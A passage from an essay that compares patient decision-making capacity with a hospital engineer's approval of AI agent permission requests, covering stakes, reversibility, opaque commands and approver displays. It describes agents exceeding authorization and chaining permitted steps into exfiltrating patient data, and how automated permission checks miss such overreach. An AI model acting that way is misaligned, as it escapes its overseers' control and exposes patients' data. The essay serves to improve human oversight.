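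This calculation requires Ines to be more certain when the stakes are higher. In practice, she needs more ability to reach that certainty, so the calculation differs from the view that only the evidence should vary. Almost any engineer could tell that a script is probably sound. To know that the chance of a fault is below 1%, Ines has to think of patients who share a name and a date of birth and find out how many there are. With the backup, she needs to know less, so the hospital can respond to high stakes by making an action reversible as well as by finding a better approver.

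Some opponents deny that risk matters in itself, and say that high-risk decisions need more ability only because they tend to be more complicated. AI agents provide a clear counterexample, because a short, simple command can delete every file a hospital has. Ines would need no more intelligence to understand that command than one that deletes a single temporary file, but she would need to be much surer that it targeted the right files.

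The most discussed objection to a variable threshold is that it lets a patient be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Some defenders consider this odd but tolerable. Others say that consenting and refusing are separate decisions. Still others say that a risky refusal only gives doctors more reason to check the patient's competence, and that the result should apply to both accepting and refusing.

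The difference is easier to accept in an approver. Someone who doesn't understand a permission request can often reasonably refuse it, but should almost never approve it. This holds when refusing leaves things as they are and Ines can change her mind later. At ten to six, with the nurses about to start, refusing also harms people, so she would need to understand what the printouts leave out before she could refuse responsibly.

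Managers who want a hospital's systems running could abuse a variable threshold by questioning the fitness of engineers who refuse requests but never of those who approve them. Clinicians seem to do something similar, since in the English audit findings of incapacity were far more common among patients who disagreed with their doctors. The hospital could guard against this by setting the threshold for each kind of action before any request arrives and by reviewing some approvals as well as refusals.

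### Requests that nobody can explain

High stakes do not always call for a calmer or more caring approver. Suppose Ines is rested, conscientious and free from pressure, and thinks of her own mother when she thinks of the patients. If she can't find out what the script does, she still won't know whether it will put the wrong drug in someone's record. Her concern may make her look for help, and her self-control may keep her from guessing, but if she approves the request anyway, the patients are no safer than if an indifferent engineer had approved it.

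The four-abilities model reflects this by requiring each ability separately, so a patient who fails to understand her diagnosis cannot make up for it by reasoning well. Adding emotion or values to the list would not change that. Proposals like Navin's, which let some patients refuse treatment without comparing every option, are little help to an approver. Mrs P may not need to understand dialysis fully to know that she wants no more tubes in her own body, but Ines cannot consent on behalf of 4,000 people to something she does not understand.

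Many permission requests make understanding needlessly hard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run setup.py. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains, so an approver who reads the whole request still doesn't know what she has allowed. A better request would show which files will change and whether she can get them back. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends showing how easily an action can be undone, so that approvers don't treat every action of the same type as equally risky.

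An approver can also understand each step but miss what the steps do together. Ines might allow an agent to copy some records to a temporary folder, and an hour later allow it to send the folder's contents to an outside company for testing. Either request could be acceptable alone, but together they send patients' data out of the hospital. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a better display can help approvers notice such combinations. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or deny 12 proposed actions. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions chronologically and the other linked them to show their cumulative consequences. Any difference between those two groups would come from how the facts were arranged and not from how much the approvers knew, although chance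 could have a large influence with only 20 people in each group.

No display will make every action understandable to every approver. Some scripts are too long to read before a deadline, and others require knowledge that only a few specialists have. An automated check could make the decision instead, but such checks also have limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a test called AmPermBench. When the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems in that test missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Although Anthropic has a poor opinion of manual review, it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

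Ines can call the colleague who wrote the script. He may tell her that it also compares patients' hospital numbers, or that it does not and he never meant anyone to run it on live records. Either reply would give her information to base her decision on. If he does not answer, she can make the backup, ask the agent to merge ten pairs and check those by hand. If neither is possible before six, she should refuse, and the nurses should use the printouts.
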